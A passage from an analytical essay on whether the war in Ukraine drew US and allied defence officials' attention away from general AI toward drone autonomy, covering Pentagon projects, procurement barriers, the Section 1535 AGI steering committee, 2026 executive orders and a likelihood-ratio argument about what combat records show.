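Hegseth went further on 30 September, when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it will have "service-like authorities" and should open on 1 October 2027, if Congress passes the necessary legislation. In the meantime, a team called Project Agincourt will test a way of buying weapons that connects troops directly with engineers and companies. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that the services will create career paths for autonomy specialists and that each will set up its own component of the command.

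This time, Ukraine was explicitly part of the stated reason. "Ukraine's lesson is not that one type of drone wins wars," Hegseth said, concluding instead that armed forces need a system built to adapt. That lesson is about organisation and would apply just as well to drones with no AI.

In the same speech, he credited the spread of cheap precision strike to "cheap compute, superintelligence, and advanced commercial manufacturing", according to Reuters' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Computing power and manufacturing did help, but nobody has built a superintelligence, and the AI on Ukrainian drones is mostly small vision models. The remark suggests that the official in charge of American drone policy does not clearly distinguish narrow autonomy from general AI.

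Ukraine faced a similar decision in late 2023, when its military leaders had to choose whether to create a separate branch for unmanned systems (Honcharuk, *Winning Time*, 2026). They went on to form the Unmanned Systems Forces. If the American command opens on time, it will do so almost four years after Ukraine's choice. The retired general David Petraeus praised the new American command but called for "urgent revolutionary institutional change" (Livingstone, *US military needs ‘urgent revolutionary institutional change’ to prepare for modern war*, 2026).

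Between 2023 and 2026, the official reason shifted from China towards Ukraine, but what officials wanted stayed much the same. The shift may mean little, since a secretary who wants cheap drones can cite whichever country will persuade the audience. Steckler thinks that competition with China and the war in Ukraine both increased the political will to buy new technology. The two reasons are also compatible, because planners can use methods from Ukraine to prepare for a war with China. *What The Army's Pacific Commanders Are Learning From Ukraine And Iran Conflicts* (Altman, 2026) describes how those distant wars are changing the way the Army trains and equips for the Pacific.

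### The seven projects of January 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is a useful check because it covers every kind of AI. It ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and named seven "pace-setting projects". Explaining the push in a speech at SpaceX, Hegseth said the United States had to win "the strategic competition for 21st century technological supremacy" (Fox Business, *Hegseth announces push to make US leader in AI*). His reason seems to have much more to do with competition with China than with lessons from the war in Ukraine.

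The descriptions below come from Stanley's testimony and from Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), an interview with Andrew Mapes, one of Stanley's deputies.

| Project | What it is for | Closest to |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Semi-autonomous drone swarms that work with people | Drone autonomy |
| GenAI.mil | Frontier models for staff across the department | General-purpose models |
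| Agent Network | AI agents inside command systems such as Maven | General-purpose models |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work | General-purpose models |
| Ender's Foundry | Simulations for testing tactics and human-machine teams | Either |
| Open Arsenal | Turning intelligence into military capabilities faster | Unclear |
| Project GRANT | Making deterrence more dynamic | Unclear |

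Only one of the seven projects is plainly about drones, and three are plainly about general-purpose models. This suggests the war did not persuade officials that drone autonomy was the only military AI worth having. But the number of projects doesn't show how the money is divided, and the office in charge of them mainly deals in data and software. Most of the money for drones goes through other offices.

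In *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the strategy treats AI like electricity, something to put into many different systems. Horowitz and Kahn had used the same comparison to argue for adoption. Clark worried about trust, which the strategy does not discuss. Someone has to determine how accurate an AI system is before a commander relies on it, and that check matters more for a drone swarm than for a tool that drafts memos.

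### Why the drones came slowly

Steckler's August 2026 study sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups and uses autonomous drones as its test case. The first group is technical. The best recognition models that fit on a small device perform about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions, and models that can reason about what they see are far too slow for a small drone. American weapons have had target recognition and terminal guidance for decades, but Ukraine made these functions cheaper. One Ukrainian firm, The Fourth Law, sells guidance modules for $300.

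The second obstacle is culture, seen in the Army's failure to learn from its own wars. In Iraq in 2006, a commander paired drones with Apache helicopters and found that mission success rose from 80 to as much as 95 per cent. From 2014 the Army tried to repeat this with the ageing Shadow drone, which took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that an Apache could handle. Some units deployed without their Shadows. The Army still kept the pairing until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. In 2016 the general in charge of Army aviation training said that buying too many drones would start "taking away from manned platforms".

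The third and fourth barriers are bureaucracy and politics, which reinforce each other. The Air Force spent more than a decade trying to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, to pay for one better suited to jamming. Congress repeatedly refused because it disliked the replacement plans. The fifth barrier is industrial and includes the dependence on Chinese parts that makes American drones so expensive.

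Steckler does not want to remove the sixth barrier, testing. Ukraine cut its approval process for drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks, which makes sense when soldiers can throw away a cheap model that fails. The Pentagon has cut its testing office's staff by almost three-quarters, but testing is the wrong stage at which to save time on a large autonomous weapon that may operate near civilians or friendly troops.

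The last two barriers appear after a weapon arrives. The first is that units have to work out how to use it, and Replicator came with no new doctrine to help them. During the fighting with the Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off installing AI-based software because of doubts about using it in combat. The second is the time it takes to get human approval. Pilots told Steckler that permission to fire took about five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s but up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. An autonomous drone that needed the same permission would face the same delay.

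Steckler deliberately chose a hard case. Software is much easier to spread than drones. At the Pentagon, GenAI.mil gained its 1.2 million users within months, while Replicator took two years to deliver hundreds of aircraft. Much of that difference comes from factories, contracts and training, so it does not show that officials cared far more about chatbots than about drones. Budgets and reorganisations are a better measure of what officials think is important than deliveries are.

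### Watching the war and learning from it

Lieutenant General Curtis Buzzard led the American and NATO commands that support Ukraine and made more than 30 trips there in two years. In *Are the United States and Its Allies Learning Quickly Enough*, Buzzard (2026) writes that "watching a war is not the same as learning from it". He describes learning as a cycle in which an armed force observes something, works out why it happened, changes its equipment or tactics, tries the change in training or combat, and starts again. The West has plenty of liaison officers, analysts and classified reports to observe the war, but Buzzard doubts that it completes the other steps fast enough. He also asks whether it is learning faster than Russia, China, Iran and North Korea.

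The exercise in Germany in which Ukrainians beat an American armoured brigade gives him some support. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, starts from that exercise in *We Need to Do Better* (2026) and asks whether the Australian army would have done better. In a later article, *Fast Following* (Ryan, 2026), he argues that armies should get good at copying and improving other countries' proven inventions, and that Western armies are still slow to do this.

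Some officers reply that the US Army would fight differently from Ukraine's. Andreasen, the helicopter instructor who wants the Army to license Delta, rejects this in *“We Fight Differently” Is Not a Plan* (Andreasen, 2026). After living in Kyiv and watching Ukrainians use drones, he was sure the Army would struggle in such a war. The officers' argument does give some reason not to copy Ukraine's whole force, since the United States has far more air power. One exercise also cannot show how a complete American force would perform. But the argument is a much weaker excuse for an armoured brigade that cannot cope with drones.

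The gap in speed was also already known. In his 2023 study for CSIS, *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs*, Allen examined why Ukrainian volunteers could field useful military AI software in weeks while much of the Pentagon struggled with far more time and money. He told DefenseScoop (2023) that Ukraine's speed was the first thing that really surprised him. Officials therefore had a clear description of the problem about three months before Hicks announced Replicator, but the programme still encountered it.

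The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Steckler that even in Ukraine, some of the most senior leaders resisted FPV drones at first, and fibre-optic ones later, because they seemed low-tech. They gave way when the alternative was losing more territory. Peacetime officials don't face that pressure, which probably explains more of their delay than a failure to notice what was happening.

### A lesson about price and a lesson about AI

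Much of what people call the AI lesson of Ukraine would still hold if every drone had a human pilot. CSIS (2025) describes a "democratization of air power" and quotes Air Marshal Edward Stringer, a retired British officer, who said that a force could now do most of what an air force does "for the price of a drone, a laptop, and some imagination", a claim that does not depend on AI. Buzzard's summary of what Ukraine has achieved gives weight to drones, electronic warfare, artillery and mines, and mentions "nascent AI systems" as part of long-range strike.

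Officials who see the war as a lesson about price buy piloted drones, spare batteries and places at flying schools, while those who see it as a lesson about AI buy guidance modules, onboard computers and labelled footage. Ukraine buys both, but it trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting, so it clearly did not expect software to replace them soon.

The more a country pays for its drones, though, the stronger its case for putting AI on them, and the United States pays a lot. If a drone costs c and hits with probability p, each hit costs c/p on average. A $300 terminal-guidance module therefore pays for itself when it raises the hit rate by a larger percentage than it raises the price. On a $1,000 Ukrainian drone that hits 15 per cent of the time, the module has to raise the rate above 19.5 per cent. On a $5,000 American drone with the same initial hit rate, it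 has to raise the rate above only 15.9 per cent. Even the more sceptical estimates of hit rates with terminal guidance are well above that, provided the module works on the drone in question.

This sum leaves out cable drones and covers only terminal guidance, so it does not support the case for weapons that choose their own targets. Asked to choose between AI tools and autonomous systems for troops, Hegseth said "it has to be both" and cited Ukraine as proof that autonomy was already reshaping war, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Pushes AI, Autonomy, Golden Dome in Defense Plan*. But the best-documented American purchases so far have been of cheap drones that people fly, and most of the large sums for autonomy are still requests.

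### Britain, Germany and China

Britain drew both lessons in its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 and kept them fairly distinct. On quantity, the review proposed that the Army get only 20 per cent of its fighting power from crewed vehicles and aircraft, with 40 per cent from reusable drones and 40 per cent from things used once, such as shells, missiles and one-way attack drones. On AI, it proposed a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. The government promised more than £1 billion for the web and pointed to Ukraine's early success with faster targeting. The web resembles Delta much more than a drone that finds and attacks targets by itself, so the lesson Britain drew about AI was largely about headquarters.

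Germany has put more emphasis on the software in its weapons. In February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved first orders of loitering munitions worth roughly half a billion euros from two young German companies, Helsing and Stark. Helsing had already supplied drones to Ukraine and advertises onboard AI that keeps its weapons working under jamming. These orders and Germany's plan to adopt Delta make Germany a clearer case than the United States of a country buying narrow autonomy because of the war. However, German industry had a stake in drawing that lesson from the war, and the orders are tiny compared with Ukraine's drone production.

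China's 2019 defence white paper said that war was moving towards "intelligent warfare" before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so Chinese purchases of autonomous weapons are not in themselves evidence that the war changed Chinese thinking. Chinese military writers have followed the war closely, and one theme in their recent work is how to beat an enemy who depends on AI. Steckler cites reports that China is training soldiers for "counter-AI warfare", in which they corrupt the enemy's data, exploit weaknesses in its algorithms and attack the data centres that run them. Russia and Ukraine already practise a crude version with inflatable decoys, fake bunkers and cloaks that hide body heat. An army that bought autonomous drones because they did well against jammers would also have to test them against an enemy who has studied what they were trained to recognise.

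## Whether defence officials now pay less attention to general AI

The war in Ukraine drew defence officials' attention away from AGI only if that attention has fallen since February 2022, or grown more slowly than it would have without the war. Drone purchases do not show either, because an official who buys drones in response to the war can still plan for AGI. An outright fall was unlikely, because defence ministries had given AGI little thought before the invasion. Almost all the public evidence about what happened next is American, and much of it concerns general-purpose models as tools rather than AGI.

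### Task Force Lima and the 2024 memorandum

In August 2023, less than three weeks before she announced Replicator, Kathleen Hicks set up Task Force Lima to work out how the Pentagon could use generative AI and what the risks were. Generative AI models produce text, images or code. OpenAI had released one such model, ChatGPT, about eight months earlier. The Pentagon closed the task force in December 2024 and gave its work to a new AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which was supposed to get such tools into use faster. Hicks evidently thought the Pentagon could pursue both cheap drones and language models, though neither project involved planning for AGI.

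President Biden went further in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25) of 24 October 2024. He wrote that large language models were part of a shift towards "increasingly general-purpose" systems, and that the government urgently had to consider how these could transform national security. He expected shared, multi-purpose AI to take over many jobs that agencies had given to separate, specialised tools. Ukrainian engineers had learned nearly the opposite about drone video, where several small models worked better than one comprehensive model. Both can be right, because a headquarters does a much wider range of work than a drone.

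Biden also gave agencies deadlines for testing frontier models. The AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two models before their release. The institute was to check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether they could automate the development of other dangerous models. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, had 120 days to build the capacity to run classified tests of models' hacking ability.

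The memorandum discusses general-purpose systems rather than AGI, but it covers AI that builds more dangerous AI, which is one of the main worries of people who plan for AGI. Counting how often officials use the term "AGI" is therefore a poor measure of their attention. The war does not seem to have shaped the memorandum's argument. Thirty-two months after the invasion, Biden cited submarines, radar, satellite navigation and nuclear propulsion as technologies that had given the United States an edge.

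### From an AGI bill to Section 1535

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) on 31 July 2025, the same month as Hegseth's drone memorandum. The bill proposed creating an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Pentagon. It defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow AI built for specific tasks.

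Congress put a revised version into the annual defence policy law, enacted on 18 December 2025. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Congress removed AGI from the committee's name and dropped the definition, but the list of duties still mentions AGI four times. Congress also added work that was not in the bill, such as studying how commanders could override an AI system. It removed some of Rounds's more ambitious funding proposals, including loans and advance purchase commitments to help the Pentagon acquire AGI.

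The committee has six duties:

- to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI "more advanced than any existing" systems, including AI that approaches or achieves AGI
- to forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, from frontier models and AI agents to new kinds of chip
- to assess what rivals are doing with AI, including any pursuit of AGI
- to analyse how advanced AI in the Pentagon's networks would affect future commanders
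- to develop a strategy for adopting advanced AI, with safeguards for human decision-making and estimates of the money and staff required
- to study how enemies might use advanced AI, and how to defend against it.

Without a definition, members could argue at length about whether the models of 2026 already count as AGI. The wording of the first duty reduces this problem because it covers anything more advanced than existing AI, whatever people call it.

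The members are very senior. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, are the co-chairs. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, the Pentagon's AI chief, its chief financial officer, and the under secretaries for acquisition, research and intelligence. Congress did not list the under secretary for policy, one of the officials who must approve new autonomous weapons, but the defence secretary can add members.

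Congress told the Pentagon to establish the committee by 1 April 2026 and required the committee to meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

### What the committee has done

Nobody outside the government can tell whether the Pentagon met the April deadline. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), an analysis of the law's AI provisions, found no public material as of 30 June showing whether the committee existed or had met. It notes that the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either. In early March, before the deadline, Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) called the committee "nascent". Stanley, whom the law makes a member, mentioned neither the committee nor AGI in his written testimony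 to Congress on 14 May.

Even if the committee exists, its work may be superficial. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it could meet as few as three or four times before its report is due. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, so its busy members may leave the work to subordinates, who could write an acceptable report and postpone the difficult disagreements. But the Pentagon has used similar committees to get things done on software and autonomous systems.

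One of those busy members is Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary. He is supposed to co-chair the committee, but he also ordered that Maven become a permanent programme, and the new manager for all unmanned systems reports directly to him. If drones are taking any Pentagon official's attention away from AGI, he is a likely example, though no public record shows that this has happened.

Some members of Congress have pressed the Pentagon to do more. On 3 March 2026, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on the committee within 60 days, in a letter reproduced in his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). Banks suggested that the committee study whether AI that does AI research could give one country a lasting lead. He also wanted to know how well the United States could detect a secret Chinese data centre and how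 China might sabotage American AI development. He was worried about surprises and cited DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose progress, he wrote, had caught much of the national security community off guard in 2025.

In June, Representative Pat Harrigan offered a far more detailed plan in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in the Pentagon's AI office, which would hold war games about AGI, write emergency plans, and define several tiers of AGI for use in intelligence and procurement. All generals and admirals would study where AGI research is heading. The office would also assess the case for a secret, Pentagon-led project to build AGI. Harrigan's definition of AGI is more demanding than Rounds's because it requires expert performance in many fields, including cyberattack, persuasion and self-improvement. Because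 any member can offer an amendment, this one shows that AGI planning has supporters in Congress but not how many.

### Mythos and the orders of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because of what the company called a leap in hacking ability (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, June 2026). Defence officials therefore had a laboratory result with an obvious military use.

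Banks (2026) wrote to the administration about Mythos on 14 May. He called it an opportunity to think about the future of AI, the race with China and the government's relationship with private companies, and asked for another briefing. The Pentagon's AI chief testified in the House on the same day, and his written statement did not mention Mythos. That omission is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic could also explain it.

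On 2 June, President Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which sets up a voluntary framework for assessing the hacking abilities of frontier models. Participating companies give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the NSA will use a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models. A defence agency therefore now has a central role, unrelated to drones, in judging new general-purpose AI.

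Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not allow them back until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the combined result of such steps de facto licensing, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. The withdrawal shows that the government was willing to treat a commercial model as a security matter. It is weaker evidence about defence officials, because the Commerce Department made the decision and the government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic.

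Between those two actions, on 5 June, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It orders agencies to make the most advanced frontier models widely available to national security staff "without delay" and to buy them from several companies. It also gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The memorandum therefore covers both drones and frontier models, but it mentions neither AGI nor Ukraine.

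Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change from Biden's memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The comparison is fair, though Trump also ordered new testing methods and research into how to keep AI controllable. Basumallik and colleagues quote a blunter claim from the Pentagon's own AI strategy, issued in January, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting AI to do what people intend. The Pentagon clearly wants more general AI, and someone could reasonably conclude that it worries about it less than it did under Biden.

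Stanley's plans for computing also suggest that defence officials are still interested in general AI. In his May testimony he described an "AI Arsenal" with three tiers. National centres, each drawing 100 megawatts or more, would train "the largest, most complex foundational AI models" on classified data. Regional centres with a tenth of that power would adapt models to local needs, such as recognising a particular enemy's equipment. Portable units of up to one megawatt would analyse drone footage and other data near the front, even without a connection. The department would have little reason to build the national centres if it thought Ukraine had shown the limits of AI. Stanley justified the investment by citing China's spending on AI infrastructure, which he put at $150 billion to $300 billion. Only one of the six lessons in his testimony was about Ukraine's drones.

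### The "Super Intelligence" order

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in their official language. The Pentagon complied on 13 November by renaming its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. In Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), Stanley calls the new name "a clear signal" of where the department is going. The office's stated aim is now an "SI-First" military. These changes do not by themselves show that the Pentagon has become convinced that machines are about to surpass people.

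The order's definition rules out that reading. According to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), "super intelligence" covers exactly the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. The small image-recognition model on a Ukrainian drone would qualify, as would much older and simpler software.

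Vincent (2026) writes in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new term, "super intelligence", does not represent a technological milestone. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

The order may also be a simpler explanation for Hegseth's puzzling claim that "superintelligence" had helped to spread cheap precision strike. He made the claim on 30 September, the day after Trump signed the order, so he may have been using the new official word for AI. His remark is therefore poor evidence that he confuses narrow autonomy with general AI.

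The office's position in the Pentagon is more informative than its name. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* reports that senior officials had moved it down from the department's top leadership into the research organisation before the renaming. Since the renaming, it has also become harder to find out what the office does, including whether anyone there works on AGI. Vincent found that its website now names only Stanley and his principal deputy, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven.

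The new vocabulary will also make it harder to measure official interest by counting words. A Pentagon document that mentioned superintelligence before September 2026 was probably about very advanced AI, but one that has used the word since then may be about a chatbot or a camera.

### Whether the war held attention down

American officials and legislators have paid more attention to general-purpose models since 2022, and defence law now addresses AGI for the first time. The war in Ukraine therefore did not cause a decline in attention, but it might have slowed the increase, since officials who spent their time on drones could otherwise have done more about AGI. If so, some of them might have said so, or at least discussed the two subjects together, but the main documents give little sign of this.

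| Document | Date | Names AGI | Refers to the war in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's memorandum (NSM-25) | October 2024 | No | No |
| Hegseth's drone memorandum | July 2025 | No | Yes |
| Rounds's bill | July 2025 | Yes | No |
| Section 1535 | December 2025 | Yes | No |
| Banks's letter about the committee | March 2026 | Yes | No |
| Stanley's testimony | May 2026 | No | Yes |
| Trump's memorandum (NSPM-11) | June 2026 | No | No |
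| Harrigan's amendment | June 2026 | Yes | No |

None of the eight official texts both names AGI and refers to the war. Commentators such as Horowitz and Schneider compare the two, but the official texts seem to treat them as separate subjects. This counts against the idea that officials looked at Ukraine and consciously decided that AGI mattered less. It doesn't rule out the possibility that discussing drones left them less time for AGI without any such decision.

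Officials' interest in general AI has tracked laboratory developments much more closely than events in the war. Task Force Lima followed ChatGPT, Banks was reacting to DeepSeek and then to Mythos, and the June order came less than two months after Anthropic restricted Mythos. Interest did not fall correspondingly after dramatic events at the front. Rounds introduced his AGI bill less than two months after Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's most famous drone attack. In September 2026, Trump's order on super intelligence and Hegseth's announcement of an Autonomous Warfare Command came a day apart. Interest in drones and in general AI seems to have grown together, perhaps partly because leaders who want to look serious about technology support both.

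The most convincing evidence would come from an official who took AGI seriously before February 2022, took it less seriously afterwards, and gave the war as the reason. No such official has come forward. Hicks started projects on both drones and language models. Schmidt, who was an adviser rather than a defence official before the war, says the war changed his mind about how wars are fought, but he went on predicting very advanced AI. Colonel Faber was sceptical of AGI in 2024, but there is no record of what he thought in 2021 to compare that with.

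Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, is a partial counterexample. Years into the war, he was urging the Pentagon to prepare for AGI, and his argument was about China. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness* he recalls watching Xi Jinping's New Year's speech from his Pentagon office in 2018 and noticing *The Master Algorithm*, a popular book about machine learning, on the shelf behind Xi. He took it as a sign of how much was at stake. But Beall had left government when he made this argument, so he did not face the daily pressure to buy drones.

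No known survey has asked defence officials whether Ukraine changed their view of AGI, and no known official document gives the war as a reason to pay AGI less attention. A useful survey would ask the same people about AGI and drones every year. It could also compare officers who worked on aid to Ukraine with officers of similar rank and training who did not. If only the first group became more sceptical of AGI, there would be some direct support for the claim that the war has made officials pay less attention to it.

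### Other reasons for a quiet Pentagon

Defence officials might talk about drones much more than AGI for at least four other reasons, all of which could hold even if the war had changed no one's mind.

Scepticism about AGI predates the war. In 2017, for example, JASON advised keeping AGI work modest. Procurement habits matter too. To buy something, an armed force needs a description, a price and a quantity, which drones have and AGI lacks. Even a Pentagon that was very worried about AGI would therefore spend far more on drones, so the gap between the $50 billion request for autonomous warfare and a steering committee with no budget is weak evidence of how seriously leaders take each subject. Planning costs little, and a dozen good analysts and some of Feinberg's time would do more for the committee than another billion dollars. This makes it more worrying that Congress provided no dedicated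 staff.

Elections can also change policy faster than wars do. The sharpest change in official tone, from caution under Biden to speed under Trump, followed a change of president while the war continued. Robles (2026) reports in Defence One's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. An administration with that preference would probably have dropped some of Biden's safeguards whatever was happening in Ukraine.

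The last reason is division of labour, and it may explain the most. Defence ministries handle weapons, while AGI also raises questions about trade, intelligence, policing and the economy. In October 2026 Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under the White House. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, counts four leaders, including Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and notes that the force has no statutory authority. The Pentagon is therefore represented in the group but not in charge of it, and an official there could reasonably leave the largest questions about AI to someone else.

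Britain shows a similar split. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 took lessons about drones and faster targeting from Ukraine, while the warning about much more advanced AI came from the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November 2026. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, a release from his office, Burnham said the world could be close to a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. He called on countries to agree that people must always keep control, announced that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

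This division of responsibility is sensible, but it can leave gaps. A prime minister can negotiate a treaty on self-improving AI, but only the armed forces can plan for an enemy who has it, or decide what to do if a model they rely on stops following instructions. Congress gave much of that work to the Pentagon's steering committee, and the report due in January 2027 should be the first public evidence of whether it has been done.

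## What a combat record can show about general AI

Officials have now seen guided drones hit their targets more often, and a few weapons choose their own targets, with little help from frontier models. For this to be evidence that AGI is far off, the same drones would have to be less likely if AGI were close.

### How far drones should move an estimate of AGI

The usual way to measure the strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A claim with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and the evidence changes the odds like this:

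new odds = old odds × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

A ratio close to 1 means that the evidence hardly matters, however dramatic it looks.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI will match people across most cognitive work within five years. Armies would probably be flying drones with narrow AI either way, because a jammed drone needs a small, cheap program however capable the AI in data centres becomes. The official therefore puts the probability of seeing such drones at 0.9 if that forecast is right and 0.95 if it is wrong. The ratio of these probabilities is about 0.95, so the odds fall from 0.429 to 0.406 and the estimate falls from 30 per cent to about 29, which is too small a change to justify rewriting a defence plan.

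The drones' combat record is much stronger evidence about whether narrow autonomy is worth buying today than about general AI. Suppose an official starts at 50 per cent that narrow autonomy is worth buying, and thinks the results from the front had a probability of 0.8 if it is and 0.2 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80 per cent.

Someone could object that 0.9 is too high because, if AGI were really close, general-purpose models would already be running much more of the war. On that view, the probability of seeing a front full of narrow drones if AGI were close is only 0.5, and the estimate would fall from 30 per cent to about 18. The disagreement is about how quickly armies adopt new models. Anyone who agrees with Horowitz that governments adopt slowly should expect a war fought with narrow AI even a year or two before AGI, and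 so should not treat the drones as strong evidence against AGI being close.

More footage does not help much either. Ten reports of small models on cheap drones mostly have the same causes, so after the first report the other nine are nearly certain whether or not AGI is close. An official who applied the ratio of 0.95 separately to each report would end up at about 20 per cent, but would be counting mostly the same evidence ten times.

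In 2017, JASON declined to count autonomous weapons as a step towards AGI, which amounts to giving them a likelihood ratio of about 1. That ratio applies to failures as well as successes, so the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia and a recogniser that mistakes puddles for vehicles are both little evidence for or against AGI.

Staff work at headquarters could provide stronger evidence. Suppose an army used the best available models for months of staff work, with good data and working networks, and they kept failing. If the probability of that result were 0.2 with AGI near and 0.6 otherwise, a 30 per cent estimate that AGI is near would fall to 12.5 per cent. No army has published such a trial. Horowitz told ChinaTalk, in a discussion of Chinese espionage against AI companies, that threat arguments nobody could ever prove wrong make him nervous. By the same standard, people who expect AGI soon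 and people who dismiss it should each be able to name a result that would change their minds.

### What combat tests and benchmarks leave out

The best reason to trust a combat record is that the enemy is trying to defeat the weapon. Buzzard stresses that Russia is adapting its tactics, training and force structure to the same battlefield as Ukraine. A guidance module that still works after a year of Russian countermeasures has therefore passed a test that a fixed benchmark cannot provide, because a benchmark's pictures do not change when a model learns to recognise them.

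An enemy can also wait for bad weather before attacking. Researchers can add foggy pictures to a benchmark, but they have to decide how many, and the share they choose may not match how often an enemy attacks in fog. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that drones stop 80 per cent of attacks in clear weather and none in fog, and that one day in ten is foggy. Drones would stop 72 per cent of attacks spread evenly over all days, but only 40 per cent if the enemy made half of its attacks in fog. Jamming raises much the same problem, since an army puts its jammers where it most wants to stop drones. Buzzard notes that artillery and mines still matter, particularly when weather keeps drones from flying.

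Benchmarks also leave out supply, and even a perfect target recogniser would not help an army that had run out of ammunition. Joshi quoted a 2023 warning from the *British Army Review* that an enemy might send more waves of troops than an army has sensors to find or long-range weapons to hit.

Finally, soldiers can die or lose equipment when a tool fails at the front, so they have a strong reason to abandon tools that don't work. Ukrainian interest in AI guidance collapsed within months in 2024 after a company sold bad kits. If crews keep using a tool when they could choose something else, that is itself fairly good evidence that it works. Buzzard thinks peacetime forces cannot reproduce this urgency.

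### What the front distorts

Combat tests only the AI used at the front. On a disposable drone, that AI has to run on a cheap chip, so a poor result may be due to the chip, the camera or the training images. Such a result is very weak evidence about the best model in a data centre, which was not tested.

A country fighting for survival also buys what will help within weeks, so Ukraine's choice of drones over AGI research reflects what it needed rather than what it thought was possible. Ukraine's speed is just as hard to generalise from. Joshi pointed out that Ukraine can ignore peacetime rules about where to put an explosives factory and accepts standards no Western auditor would. It also turned an already strong software industry over to the war. Steckler expects that a total war against a country like China would remove most American barriers to military AI as well, but some technical and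 industrial problems would still take time to solve, however much money was available.

Selective publication of successes is a simpler problem, but a large one. If a unit hits with 60 of 200 drones, its hit rate is 30 per cent. If it releases video of half its hits and one in twenty of its misses, the public sees 30 hits and 7 misses, an apparent rate of 81 per cent. An official who has seen only such videos should not use the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 from the earlier example, because impressive videos would appear even if guidance were mediocre. If the probability of seeing them is 0.95 when narrow autonomy is worthwhile and 0.8 when it is not, belief that it is worthwhile rises from 50 per cent to only 54. Counts of every launch would justify a much bigger change, but armies rarely publish them.

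### Which lessons would carry to another war

The war in Ukraine has one front, mostly on land, and the two armies started with a lot of similar equipment. The war with Iran has been quite different, with AI most visible in American headquarters.

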